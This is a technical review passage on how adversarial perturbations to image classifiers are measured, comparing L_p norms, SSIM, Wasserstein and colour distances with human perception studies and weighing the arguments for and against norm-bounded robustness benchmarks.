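A measure that matched perception would give the same number in every row. L_1 comes least close to this, because it can give a large change to a few pixels the same size as an imperceptible change spread over the whole picture. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the 96 scattered pixels have an L_1 size of 35, within the customary ImageNet budget of 40. Shirian and colleagues found that capping the largest change in an L_1 attack brought the altered pictures closer to the originals, as measured by learned perceptual distances. They say this does not prove the changes are harder for people to detect, but the panda results suggest they would be.

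L_3 comes closest in the table, and Sen and colleagues reached the same conclusion from all their data. They divided each just noticeable size by the distance between the photograph and a black picture, and the resulting ratios had the smallest standard deviation under L_3. That criterion favours measures that give small ratios. Ratios of 0.01 and 0.03 have a smaller standard deviation than 0.50 and 0.55, although the first pair differs by a factor of three and the second by a tenth. The last row of the table avoids this problem and still favours L_3, but a factor of 3.3 is not a good fit.

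### Other measures in the same experiment

Sen and colleagues also rejected three alternatives to L_p norms. The earth mover's distance, as they used it, measures how much one picture's distribution of pixel values must change to match another's, ignoring where those values are. For the cat picture, people noticed a change to a small rectangle at a much lower distance than a change to the whole picture.

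To test deep features, the researchers compared images by their activations in the last hidden layer of Inception V3, an ImageNet classifier. The median distance at which people noticed a change to the macaw was 1.8 for scattered red dots and 13.6 for PGD. This gap is expected because PGD had attacked Inception V3 itself, and so had found a change that moves the network's features a long way. The result rules out using this network's features to measure attacks on the same network, but it is weaker evidence against using features from a different network.

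SSIM did not match what people saw in the panda image. When each change was just noticeable, the SSIM scores for the whole-picture change and the gradient sign change differed by far more than chance would explain.

Three photographs are enough to reject a measure that is supposed to work for every picture, because one counterexample is sufficient, but they are too few to establish L_3 as the best approximation. The procedure also made changes unusually easy to see, because participants knew that the picture was changing and could return to the original. The change would probably have to be larger for someone who sees only the altered photograph to notice it. Sen and colleagues acknowledge this, and it matters for the face-scanner operator Rozsa and colleagues had in mind.

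### What the results mean for PASS

None of the ten changes moves or rotates anything, so PASS should nearly equal SSIM here, and the evidence against SSIM is also evidence against PASS as a measure of what people notice. That evidence is indirect, because nobody computed PASS on these pictures. Sen and colleagues also computed SSIM with smaller windows than usual, 7 pixels wide, and weighted every pixel equally.

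The mismatch follows partly from the SSIM formula, though a different window would change the scores. The median participant noticed the whole-picture change to the panda at 9.5 per value, and the gradient sign change at an L_1 size of 1,068,581, or about 4 per value. In the window used earlier, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, adding 9.5 to every pixel lowers SSIM by 0.004, while uncorrelated noise of size 4 lowers it by 0.018. Two barely visible changes can therefore differ more than fourfold in 1 − SSIM.

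Rozsa and colleagues could reply that PASS should measure plausibility, not whether anyone notices a change. But SSIM has trouble with plausibility too. Sharif and colleagues report that the rotated horse has an SSIM of only 0.36 with its original, which PASS's alignment step should raise considerably. But they also swapped the faces of two actors, and the result had an SSIM of 0.95 with the original portrait. The original with noise added scored only 0.87, although it still showed the right person. In a second set, a picture with a different animal scored 0.89 and a noisy copy of the original scored 0.77. Alignment should make little difference to these pictures, which already line up, so PASS would probably rank them the same way. Rozsa and colleagues later used 0.95 as the threshold for attacks on photographs of faces.

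Other evidence is more favourable to SSIM. In Sharif and colleagues' L_2 study, people recognised far more of the high-SSIM pictures than of the low-SSIM ones when the perturbations had the same L_2 size, so SSIM can distinguish some pictures that L_2 cannot. However, the researchers had pushed SSIM towards its extremes, which ordinary attacks do not do.

### Ratings of ordinary attacks

Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, collected ratings of pictures altered by six common attacks, including DeepFool, PGD and Carlini and Wagner's. They applied each attack at five strengths to 12 ImageNet photographs, producing 360 altered pictures. In a laboratory with controlled lighting, 18 observers saw each altered picture beside its original and rated the damage from 1 ("very annoying") to 5 ("imperceptible").

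The researchers compared the average ratings with 18 measures, six of which are shown in the table. Rank correlation depends only on how a measure orders the pictures. The other correlation compares the ratings with the measure's values after fitting a curve. For both correlations, 1 is a perfect score.

| Measure | Rank correlation | Correlation after curve fitting |
|---|---|---|
| MAD (most apparent distortion) | 0.973 | 0.977 |
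| PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) | 0.958 | 0.962 |
| L_2 | 0.958 | 0.914 |
| SSIM | 0.939 | 0.936 |
| L_0 | 0.915 | 0.885 |
| L_∞ | 0.645 | 0.517 |

Fezza and colleagues conclude that L_p norms are unsuitable for measuring visible perturbations. Their results support this for L_∞, which came last on both correlations, but not for L_2, which tied for second out of 18 measures in rank correlation and beat SSIM. When all the pictures have the same size, PSNR is the L_2 distance on a reversed logarithmic scale, so the two measures rank the pictures identically. Rescaled this way, L_2 also beats SSIM on the other correlation.

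This is consistent with the panda experiment. All six attacks there use gradients, and their perturbations ranged from invisible to severe, so a measure could do well just by separating weak perturbations from strong ones. Sen and colleagues also varied the shape and colour of the change, and compared only changes that people could only just notice. L_2 seems to be a reasonable guide to how visible one kind of perturbation is at different strengths, but a poor guide across different kinds.

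How visible a change is depends especially on where it is concentrated. *Security of Facial Forensics Models Against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) reports 39,680 ratings from 775 people who compared altered face pictures with the originals. Perturbations made for individual pictures, which were local and dense, received lower ratings than random noise or a single perturbation reused for every picture. The noise and the reused perturbation scored close to 4.49 out of 5, the rating people gave a picture beside an identical copy. The researchers concluded that the root mean square change does not capture the damage done by concentrated distortions.

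Features from a different network may do better than the Inception V3 features did. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes another experiment with just noticeable differences, which covered attacks that move or recolour parts of a picture as well as L_2 and L_∞ attacks. LPIPS, computed with the 2012 network AlexNet, had a correlation of 0.94 with how visible the attacks were. LPIPS did better than L_2 even when it was computed with an untrained network.

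### Visibility at the usual budgets

More recent studies address whether the customary L_∞ budgets keep perturbations invisible. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) showed 330 people examples of altered and unaltered pictures. Each person then saw ten photographs of birds, 224 pixels square, and said whether each picture was perturbed. Every photograph appeared in five versions, one unaltered and the others attacked with L_∞ budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 out of 255.

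Participants almost always missed the smallest changes, at 1/255. They detected most changes at 4/255 and more than 80% at 8/255. Four in five pictures were altered, which might encourage people to answer "perturbed" too readily, but people who did that would have given the same answer for the 1/255 pictures. Seeing several versions of the same bird may have helped participants detect changes, even though the original was not shown alongside.

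The customary ImageNet budget of 4/255 is not safely below what people can see. In the panda experiment, the median participant noticed the gradient sign change when it altered each value by about 4 out of 255. The customary ImageNet L_2 budget of 3.0 is no safer. For PGD on the macaw, the median just noticeable L_2 size was 1,049, a root mean square change of 2.0 out of 255. The budget allows the same root mean square change on a 224 × 224 photograph.

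People detected a much smaller share of the altered pictures in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), which presents an attack on models that interpret pictures and text together. Participants looked at 25 altered and 25 unaltered pictures. They identified 27.4% of the altered ones at a budget of 8, the usual one for CIFAR-10, and 42% at a budget of 16. The difference from the bird photograph results may come from the attacks, the pictures or the instructions. The researchers were also testing their own attack.

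They also compared four attacks at the same L_∞ budget of 16. Ten participants each saw 40 pictures, ten from each attack, and had to pick the 20 that looked most perturbed. They picked 84% of the pictures from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. All 40 pictures were altered, and picking 20 of them forced the average to be 50%, so these figures compare the attacks and are not detection rates. The sample is small, but the percentages differ widely for perturbations with the same L_∞ limit.

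Researchers have tested people less often on unrestricted attacks, which have no limit on the norm. *How Real Is Real?* (2024) found that few papers on such attacks had used human tests to back their claims that the pictures look natural, and considered none of the results statistically significant. It proposed a standard procedure for these tests, and *SCOOTER* (2025) applied it to attacks that recolour pictures or generate changes with diffusion models. An attack's success rate against classifiers did not correlate with how well it escaped people's notice. No measure that compares an altered picture with its original reliably predicted people's ratings. TOPIQ came closest to ranking the attacks as people did, but its correlation with their ratings of individual pictures was rarely above 0.3, and was close to zero for three attacks, including Bhattad and colleagues' recolouring.

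## Small changes that alter the true label, and the case for keeping L_p norms

A label-changing perturbation is an edit that stays within the budget but changes what the picture shows, as in the hand-edited digits that Sharif and colleagues showed to people. Robust accuracy counts a classifier as correct when it gives such a picture its original label, even though that label no longer applies.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, study classifiers that miss such changes. They define an "invariance adversarial example" as a picture within the budget that has a different true label from the original but gets the same answer from the classifier. The new picture must have a true label, so smudging a digit until nobody can read it does not count. The budget is also needed here because, without it,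 an attacker could start from any 8 and submit an unrelated digit that the classifier already mistakes for an 8.

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives the extreme case of a classifier that always answers "3". No perturbation can change its answer, so it is perfectly robust on every 3, but it is wrong whenever a perturbation turns a 3 into something else. The paper's more realistic example is a classifier that first turns each pixel black if its value is below 0.5 and white if it is above. Most MNIST pixels are already close to 0 or 1, so this classifier withstands nearly every L_∞ perturbation smaller than 0.5. But it also discards any stroke of brightness 0.49 on a black background. If someone adds such strokes to a 1 until people read it as a 4, the classifier gives the same answer as before because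 the black-and-white picture hasn't changed.

### Why one budget cannot fit every picture

Suppose a picture has two pixels, and its true label is the side with the brighter one. Picture A has values 0.5 and 0.6, and picture B has 0.1 and 0.9, so the true label of both is "right". An L_∞ perturbation of just over 0.05 can make A's left pixel the brighter one, but B needs just over 0.4.

A budget of 0.2 is too large for A and too small for B. To be robust at 0.2 on A, a classifier must label even (0.7, 0.4) as "right", although the left pixel is brighter. On B, it can be robust at 0.2 and still mislabel (0.4, 0.6) as "left". Lowering the budget to 0.05 suits A but allows more errors near B, while raising it to 0.4 suits B but requires more wrong labels near A. Jacobsen and colleagues suspected that real data has this problem, because some pairs of digits were easier to turn into each other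 than others.

Giving each picture its own budget would help but not solve the problem. Even a budget of 0.4 for B excludes (0.7, 1.0), a brightened copy that is 0.6 away and still has the label "right". Tramèr and colleagues state this generally. Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the true label of x, and let x₂ be the picture it produces. Suppose another picture, x₁, has the same label as x but is further from x than x₂ is. A robust classifier can still misclassify x₁ if the budget is smaller than ε*(x), and must misclassify x₂ if the budget is larger.

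A perfect measure would put every picture that shares x's label closer to x than any picture that does not. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building such a measure is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Anyone with the measure could classify new pictures correctly by storing one correctly labelled picture for each label and giving each new picture the label of the nearest stored one. Conversely, anyone with a perfect classifier could define a perfect measure as 0 for two pictures with the same label and 1 otherwise.

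The proof covers any measure, including PASS, but a robustness test can use an imperfect measure if the budget is small enough that few true labels change within it. Only tests on people can show whether the usual budgets are that small.

### Turning one digit into another

Tramèr and colleagues used an algorithm to make each of 100 MNIST test digits look like a different digit. It searched the training digits with other labels for a close match, allowing small rotations, shifts and changes of shape. For L_∞, it then moved the test digit towards the match as far as the limit allowed. For L_0, it copied only some of the groups of pixels that differed, using a generative model to pick the combination most like a real digit. The successful L_0 examples changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. A member of the team also altered 50 digits by hand.

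Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw it agreed on a new label.

| Measure and budget | Success rate, algorithm | Success rate, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| L_0, no fixed budget | 55% | not reported |
| L_∞ of 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| L_∞ of 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The usual MNIST budget of 0.3 therefore includes label-changing perturbations for a sizeable share of digits, though the exact share is uncertain. For L_0, the paper lists 55 digits with a new label, 34 with the old one and 18 without agreement, a total of 107. Jacobsen and colleagues, who describe an earlier version of the study, count 48 with a new label, which brings the total to 100. For L_∞ at 0.3, they count 14 in the text, but their table says 21%. The higher figures probably include every digit whose most popular label was new,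 whether or not 70% agreed. All these figures may be too low, since a better algorithm might change more labels.

The researchers next tested six classifiers on the successfully altered digits and measured how often each chose the label that people now chose. The table shows this agreement alongside the usual robust accuracy. ABS and Binary-ABS are two versions of the "analysis by synthesis" defence, and L_0 Sparse is a defence designed for L_0. All six classifiers agreed with people on 99% of unaltered digits.

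| Classifier | Robust accuracy, L_0 of 25 | Agreement with people, L_0 | Robust accuracy, L_∞ of 0.3 | Agreement with people, L_∞ of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 80% | 0% | 33% |
| L_0 Sparse | 45% | 38% | 8% | 19% |
| ABS | 43% | 58% | 8% | 14% |
| Binary-ABS | 63% | 47% | 77% | 0% |
| Trained against L_∞ of 0.3 | 0% | 56% | 92% | 0% |
| Trained against L_2 of 2 | 40% | 27% | 1% | 5% |

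Under L_∞, the two most robust classifiers never chose the new label. The undefended classifier agreed with people most often under both norms. However, the last column covers only 21 digits, so 33% is seven digits. The L_0 columns also show only a loose relation between robustness and agreement with people, since Binary-ABS was more robust than the classifier trained against L_2 but agreed with people more often.

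The comparison with an undefended classifier is less reliable than it looks in the table. In Jacobsen and colleagues' version, the undefended classifier agreed with people on 54% of the L_0 digits and none of the L_∞ ones. The results for the defended classifiers were mostly the same. By those figures, two of the defended classifiers did slightly better than the undefended one on the L_0 digits.

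Another experiment gives better evidence because it used one network design and varied only the training budget. The larger the budget, the less often the network agreed with people about label-changing perturbations. Training at an L_∞ budget of 0.2 gave almost no protection at 0.3, where robust accuracy was only 6%, but it already made the network worse than an undefended one at recognising label changes of 0.3 or more. At 0.4, where Sharma and Chen's training had failed completely, Tramèr and colleagues' network reached a robust accuracy of 90%. They had begun training against a weaker attack, which may explain the difference.

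### A certificate for the wrong answer

One classifier had been proved to give at least 87% of the MNIST test digits their original label under every L_∞ perturbation up to 0.4. On Tramèr and colleagues' 100 generated examples at that budget, it gave the original label 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time (60% in the paper's introduction). On the 50 digits altered by hand, it matched people's labels 12% of the time, about as often as guessing would.

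The proof is correct, but it shows only that the answer does not change, and an unchanging answer is right only if the true label does not change either. Any certificate, including the smoothing radius R described earlier, has this limitation if its certified distance is larger than ε*(x).

Tramèr and colleagues argue that a classifier can be insensitive to such large changes and still do well on ordinary test digits because the dataset is narrow. The digits in MNIST are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white, so even an unlimited sample of them might never include the altered digits. The classifier can then rely on features that predict the label within the dataset but do not define it. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST, and perturbations of 0.4 hardly affect that number.

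In a simplified version of their artificial problem, the true label is the sign of a feature that equals +0.5 or −0.5. A second feature, equal to +1 or −1, has the same sign in 99% of the dataset. A classifier that uses only the second feature is right 99% of the time and withstands every L_∞ perturbation smaller than 1. But a change slightly larger than 0.5 to the first feature reverses the true label without changing the classifier's answer.

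Adding training pictures that vary the misleading feature should discourage networks from relying on it. When Tramèr and colleagues also rotated and shifted the training digits, their networks agreed with people more often, but those trained against large perturbations still agreed less often than an undefended network.

The paper argues that any dataset with small objects has the same problem, because an attacker can paint over the object. Its ImageNet examples replace a goldfinch with a pineapple and a hermit crab with a strawberry, at L_2 sizes of 19 and 22. The customary budget is far smaller, at 3.0, which is enough to change only 12 pixels if each changes by half the range in all three colours. The examples show that L_2 cannot separate meaningful changes from meaningless ones, but they do not show that the customary ImageNet budget is too large.

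### Label changes at the usual CIFAR-10 budget

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, looked for changes in the true label at the usual L_∞ budget of 8/255. They first trained a network that correctly classified 73.71% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images under AutoAttack, a record at the time. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports that robust accuracy on RobustBench had risen from 44% to 71% over the preceding six years.

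Three members of the team and GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 attacked pictures that the network had got wrong. The team counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. The other 727 pictures, 7.3% of the test set, were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the people chose the same wrong label as the network, so the attack had apparently changed the picture into one of a different animal or vehicle. The remaining invalid pictures did not clearly show anything.

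The researchers also estimated human accuracy on the whole test set. If people labelled the other 7,371 pictures correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.46%. This is close to a limit for networks that the team had calculated separately. They trained networks of different sizes on different amounts of artificial data, then fitted formulas for how the loss falls as size, data and data quality increase. With unlimited resources, the formulas predict a robust accuracy of about 90%. Reaching that accuracy with present methods would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024.

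The two estimates agree more closely than their precision justifies. People averaged about 64% on the 2,629 attacked pictures, which the paper gives as 25% below their score on the unaltered versions. They therefore mislabelled more than a tenth of the originals, and some of the missing 10% is ordinary human error on tiny pictures. All three people worked on the project. With a larger panel, more pictures would have counted as valid, because one confident correct answer is enough.

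Whether perfect robustness at this budget is impossible, as Bartoldson and colleagues conclude, depends on how the classifier behaves. A classifier that always agreed with people would reject the old label on the 727 invalid pictures, so it could score at most about 92.7%, apart from lucky guesses. An attack aimed at people's judgments might find more such pictures and lower that maximum. A classifier that kept the old label however the attack changed the picture could score higher, as the certified MNIST classifier shows. A CIFAR-10 score well above 93% at 8/255 would therefore suggest that the classifier had become insensitive to changes that alter the true label.

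The team proposes removing invalid pictures from the benchmark. Without the 727 invalid pictures, their network scores 79.49% and the estimate for people rises to 96.46%. But the attack made these pictures for one network and would make different ones for another, so somebody would have to repeat the labelling for each new defence. This labelling probably matters most for well-defended networks. Bartoldson and colleagues cite an ImageNet experiment in which perturbations misled people more easily when the attacked network had been trained to resist attacks. An undefended network makes errors after much smaller changes, so an attack on it seldom has to alter what the picture shows.

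### The argument for L_p norms

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), by Carlini, Athalye and colleagues including Goodfellow and members of the Madry Lab, defends L_p limits because they are precise, though it concedes that they do not match real threats well. An attack can refute a claim of 70% robust accuracy at an L_∞ budget of 8/255 by bringing accuracy below 70% within that budget. If a defence states no limit, its claims are either untestable or trivially false, since an attacker who may replace the whole image always wins.

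L_p limits are also easy to enforce, because a computer can check the size of a perturbation almost instantly and nobody has to look at the result. Gilmer and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of L_p limits, describe this advantage as label propagation, meaning that the known label of one picture is applied to all the pictures near it. Most of the available proofs of robustness also depend on norms.

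Robustness to small L_p perturbations does not imply robustness to realistic attacks. But Carlini and colleagues consider it almost certain that a classifier that is not robust to small L_p perturbations is not robust to realistic attacks either, because a realistic attacker can usually do everything an L_p attacker can, and more. This holds for an attacker who uploads an image file and controls every pixel. It is less clear for one who puts stickers on a road sign, because the attacker cannot set individual pixels and the camera's view of the sign changes with distance and light.

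Carlini and colleagues also study robustness for two reasons that don't involve an attacker. The first is to learn how badly a system can fail by accident. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, while a directed search may find it quickly. The second is to measure how far machine vision is from human vision. Neither reason depends on whether an attacker would choose a small perturbation.

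### Attackers whom a small norm does not bind

Most papers on defences cite security as their motivation, but Gilmer and colleagues find the L_p limit hard to justify on those grounds. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers must make changes that are indistinguishable from the original, and as of 2018 they had found no compelling case. Some attackers, like the boxing pirates, have to preserve content, while others only need an input that looks innocent or carries a particular message. A spammer, for example, can compose an image from scratch, with no original to stay close to.

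The stop sign example does not fit a limit on perturbation size either. An attacker who wants cars to miss the sign can knock it over or put a bag over it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle. Cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because the wind blows them down. Malware writers already encrypt and rearrange their programs, and have no reason to limit themselves to a few changes in the features a detector measures.

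Gilmer and colleagues also describe an attack in which the attacker submits ordinary inputs, without perturbing them, until the classifier gets one wrong. Defences often make this easier by lowering accuracy on ordinary inputs. For example, Bartoldson and colleagues' record network classifies 93.68% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, so it misclassifies about one in 16, while the best undefended networks make almost no mistakes. In one comparison that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, a defended model was a better choice than an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

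Robustness inside the budget did not extend to simple changes outside it. Gilmer and colleagues tested the Madry Lab's MNIST network by altering only the background around the digit, without limit. The network's accuracy fell to 0%, although the digits stayed readable. Drawing random lines across the picture also fooled the network, after a median of six attempts. Goodfellow and colleagues had originally proposed L_p perturbations as a toy problem, hoping its solution would carry over to harder ones. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the best solutions mostly optimise the L_p score directly and have not carried over.

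Goodfellow, who also co-wrote that paper, disagrees with it on two points. He says that security depends less on the total number of errors than on whether an attacker can find and repeat them, and that a gradient step finds errors very predictably even though they occupy a negligible part of the input space. He also defends research on small perturbations as basic science that may help security later.

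Borji's opinion piece *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* goes further and calls the bounded perturbation contrived. Nobody watches the inputs to a system that checks millions of faces, so an attacker has no need to hide the change. Borji also thinks the limit on perturbation size has kept researchers working on kinds of network that may never be robust. He would allow any change that preserves the true label, including rotation, blur and visible noise, and plot accuracy against the size of the change, as psychologists do for human observers.

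This definition is closer to what people mean by robustness, but someone has to decide whether each changed picture still has its old label. That decision is easy to make once for all pictures when the change is a rotation of a few degrees, but when an algorithm searches freely for errors, a person would have to check each result.

### What an error within the budget proves

The case for L_p norms is strongest when a classifier fails at a very small perturbation budget. If changing each pixel by one 8-bit step makes a classifier label a panda as something else, the classifier is wrong. Showing this doesn't require a model of human vision, because anyone can look at the perturbed picture and confirm that it still shows a panda.

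The same conclusion needs checking at the customary budgets. Of the 2,629 errors that AutoAttack found in Bartoldson and colleagues' network, 727 (28%) were on invalid pictures, in which people could not reliably see the original object either. The other 1,902 are still failures, so the network is clearly less robust than people, but the benchmark exaggerates the gap.

Success within the budget shows only that the classifier's answer stays the same under a defined set of changes. A certificate can prove this for the pictures tested, but Carlini and colleagues point out that the proof doesn't cover new pictures, which are mostly what a user cares about. Nor does success show that the classifier withstands a shift, a line across the picture or an attacker who can make any change. At large budgets, keeping the same answer may not even be desirable. If two MNIST classifiers have robust accuracies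 of 80% and 90% at 0.3, the second could score higher because it resists more meaningless changes or because it ignores a greater number of meaningful ones, and we can't tell which from the scores.

The two sides' practical advice differs less than their arguments suggest. Carlini and colleagues tell researchers to justify any L_p limit they use and, if they present a defence as general, to test it on rotations, shifts, common kinds of image damage and random noise. Gilmer and colleagues accept the study of small perturbations if researchers give a specific reason for it, though they expect that reason will usually not be security.

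## Distances other than L_p and PASS

Testing a classifier on rotations and shifts, as Carlini and colleagues advise, requires a limit on how far the picture may turn or move. The simplest choice is to limit the transformation itself. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) studies an attacker who picks an angle, a horizontal shift and a vertical shift, each up to a set maximum. A turn of 5 degrees then counts as small however many pixels it changes. PASS, by contrast, does not limit the changes that its alignment step undoes. A test with limits on angle and shift covers only those transformations, so a classifier that passes it may still fail when a few pixels change colour.

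Engstrom and colleagues found that methods that follow the gradient do not reliably find the worst rotation and shift, although they usually work well for L_p norms. A likely reason is that the loss rises and falls several times as the picture turns, so the search stops at a nearby peak. Because only three numbers define the rotation and shift, an attacker can try a grid of values instead. For example, 31 angles, seven horizontal shifts and seven vertical shifts give 1,519 pictures, which a classifier can process quickly. Training on randomly rotated and shifted pictures gave relatively little protection. Training against the worst cases helped much more, as did combining the classifier's answers on several versions of the same input.

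### Moving each pixel separately

An attack called stAdv gives every pixel its own displacement. As Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, describe it, the attack computes the new picture by interpolating between the old pixels, and it penalises displacements that differ between neighbours. If pixel p moves by (u_p, v_p), the penalty is the sum of

√((u_p − u_q)² + (v_p − v_q)²)

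over every pixel p and each of its four neighbours q. A gentle bend in a pen stroke costs little, and tearing the stroke apart costs a lot.

The penalty measures how unevenly the pixels move, not how far. Shifting a whole picture by ten pixels gives a penalty of zero because all the displacements are equal, so ruling out large shifts requires a cap on displacement as well. Moving one pixel in the middle by one step gives a penalty of 8, since the sum counts each of its four pairs twice. Turning a 28 × 28 picture by 10 degrees gives about 527, even though most people would find that harmless. According to Ghildyal and Liu, the attack's inventors tested its pictures on people, who could not distinguish them from the originals. The test does not show that every picture with a low penalty is indistinguishable from its original.

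### The cost of moving brightness

*Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (Wong, Schmidt and Kolter, 2019) measures perturbations by the Wasserstein distance, which treats brightness as a material that can be moved around the picture. The distance is the smallest total movement that turns one picture into the other, where each movement counts as the amount of brightness moved times the distance it travels. The usual version first scales each colour's total brightness to 1, so for a grey picture the result is the average distance that the brightness travels, in pixels. Sen and colleagues rejected a different earth mover's distance, which ignored where the pixel values were.

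The table compares two ways of changing a 28 × 28 image of a white vertical band, 14 pixels wide, in the middle of a black background. One moves the band sideways. The other fades the image by lowering every white pixel to 0.8 and raising every black pixel to 0.2.

| Change | L_2 | L_∞ | Wasserstein distance | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band moves by one pixel | 7.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 pixel |
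| Band moves by two pixels | 10.6 | 1 | 2 | 2 pixels |
| Band fades | 5.6 | 0.2 | 1.4 | none produces it |

Fading is a smaller change than the one-pixel shift by L_2 but a larger one by Wasserstein distance, because a fifth of the white has to travel seven pixels to reach the black areas. Wong and colleagues illustrate the same contrast with a change in grey that is small by L_∞ but moves brightness halfway across the picture. Displacement is a natural measure of the two shifts, but it cannot measure the fading, because moving the pixels of a black-and-white picture cannot turn whole areas grey.

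Because of the scaling step, dimming a picture adds nothing to the measured distance: dividing every pixel by the same number leaves the scaled picture unchanged. In *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses*, Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020) divided the pixels of the MNIST test digits by 30. A classifier that Wong and colleagues had trained to resist Wasserstein attacks misclassified 86% of the dimmed digits, all at a distance of 0 from the originals. Hu and colleagues fixed this by requiring the changed picture to have the same total brightness as the original.

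However, their rule excludes the standard example of a harmless shift. If a picture is black on the left and white on the right, moving the edge one pixel to the left raises the number of white pixels from 392 to 420, so the rule excludes the shifted picture at any budget. It allows the shift of the white band only because no white enters or leaves at the border.

Hu and colleagues also found that the original attack left most of the budget unused. It brought each picture inside the distance limit and then forced the pixels back into the range from 0 to 1, which can push the picture outside the limit again. This rarely mattered while the attack used less than half its budget. With stronger attacks, forcing the pixels back into range put the pictures over the limit by 50% on average, so they wrote an algorithm that enforces both limits together. Their attack also takes larger steps and follows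 the gradient itself instead of only its signs. The table shows the accuracy of Wong and colleagues' MNIST classifier under both attacks. Hu and colleagues multiply each distance by the number of pixels, so the table gives their distances divided by 784.

| Wasserstein budget, in pixels | Accuracy, original attack | Accuracy, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 100% | 68% |
| 0.13 | 94% | 39% |
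| 0.26 | 91% | 8% |
| 0.64 | 83% | 1% |
| 1.28 | 71% | 1% |

At a budget of 0.13, larger steps alone lowered accuracy only from 94% to 88%, so most of the attack's improvement came from the change of direction. Like defensive distillation, the classifier had looked robust because the first attack on it was weak.

Moving a digit by one pixel puts it at a Wasserstein distance of exactly 1 from the original. A budget large enough to allow that shift also allows an attack that fools this classifier on almost every digit, and some of those attacks may change which digit people see. Limiting Wasserstein distance therefore allows harmless shifts but does not separate them from other changes.

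*Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (2020) reports that L_p attacks tend to alter the background, while Wasserstein attacks rearrange the brightness already in the image. These definitions also keep brightness within its own colour channel, so red cannot become green, however large the perturbation budget. Wong and colleagues found that existing certified defences do not extend easily to the Wasserstein distance, and Hu and colleagues report that classifiers trained against Wasserstein attacks did not withstand real-world distortions.

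### Differences in colour

Equal changes in red, green and blue values do not look equally large to people. Perceptual colour distances are meant to correct for this. The simplest is the straight-line distance between two colours in CIELAB, a standard system that describes each colour with one number for lightness, one for green against red and one for blue against yellow.

Suppose a mid-grey pixel has the value 128 in all three colours. Raising all three by 20 makes a lighter grey, with an L_2 change of 35 and a CIELAB distance of 7.7. Raising only green by 20 gives a smaller L_2 change, 20, but a larger CIELAB distance, 15.0, because it tints the pixel as well as changing its CIELAB lightness by 5.7. An attack can use this difference by making larger changes to lightness and smaller ones to tint. Hameed and György, in *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks*, mention a 2020 attack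 by Zhao and colleagues that limits its changes by perceptual colour distance.

Hu and colleagues describe a related approach, in which an attack recolours every pixel with the same function and limits the function, the colours it produces, or both. If the function depends only on a pixel's colour, pixels that matched before still match afterwards, so a plain blue sky stays plain. An attack that changes each pixel separately can add speckles to that sky, even when it limits the colour distance.

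Neither approach accounts for movement. When the white band shifts by one pixel, the pixels along its edges switch between black and white, which is the largest possible difference in lightness. Colour distance also ignores the surroundings, so a faint dot counts the same on a clear sky as in gravel.

### SSIM as the limit on an attack

SSIM takes account of each pixel's surroundings, and Hameed and György built an attack that uses it in place of a norm. The attack looks for a misclassified picture whose SSIM with the original stays above a minimum. SSIM as a whole is awkward to optimise, so they set separate minimums for the brightness term and for the combined contrast and structure term. One version of the attack starts from the original picture. Another takes the result of the elastic net attack, which penalises L_1 and L_2 together, and improves it.

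The constraint as written uses the mean and spread of the whole picture instead of small windows, so the second minimum is close to an L_2 limit that is looser for pictures with more contrast. The reported scores must come from small windows, however. The changes in two altered copies of the same 3 are nearly equal in L_1 (about 10.9), L_2 (2.7) and L_∞ (1.0), but the copies score 0.39 and 0.58. The whole-picture formula could not give scores that low for such a small L_2 change to a typical digit. The copy that scores 0.39, from the elastic net attack, is almost unrecognisable, while the other is easy to read.

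The attacks were tested on an MNIST network trained to resist L_∞ perturbations of 0.3. PGD fooled it on only 7% of digits at that budget. The elastic net attack and both versions of the SSIM attack fooled it on all or nearly all digits, and on more than 80% even when the altered digit had to have an SSIM score of at least 0.8. The elastic net attack did about as well as the SSIM attacks at that score, so the gap with PGD shows the effect of dropping the L_∞ limit more than the strength of SSIM.

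SSIM made more difference on CIFAR-10. A defence called feature scattering still classified 47% of pictures correctly under PGD at an L_∞ budget of 20/255, two and a half times the usual one. With no minimum score, the SSIM attack fooled it on all 1,000 sampled pictures. With a minimum of 0.9, the attack's success rate was 20 percentage points higher than the elastic net attack's. SSIM also helped check results. Some low-scoring PGD pictures at 20/255 no longer showed their original subject, and aeroplanes and deer had come to look like a frog, a dog and a bird. Counting these as errors understates the classifier's robustness. Keeping the highest-scoring successful picture from each PGD run, instead of the last one, raised the success rate by 6 to 11 percentage points when pictures had to score at least 0.8.

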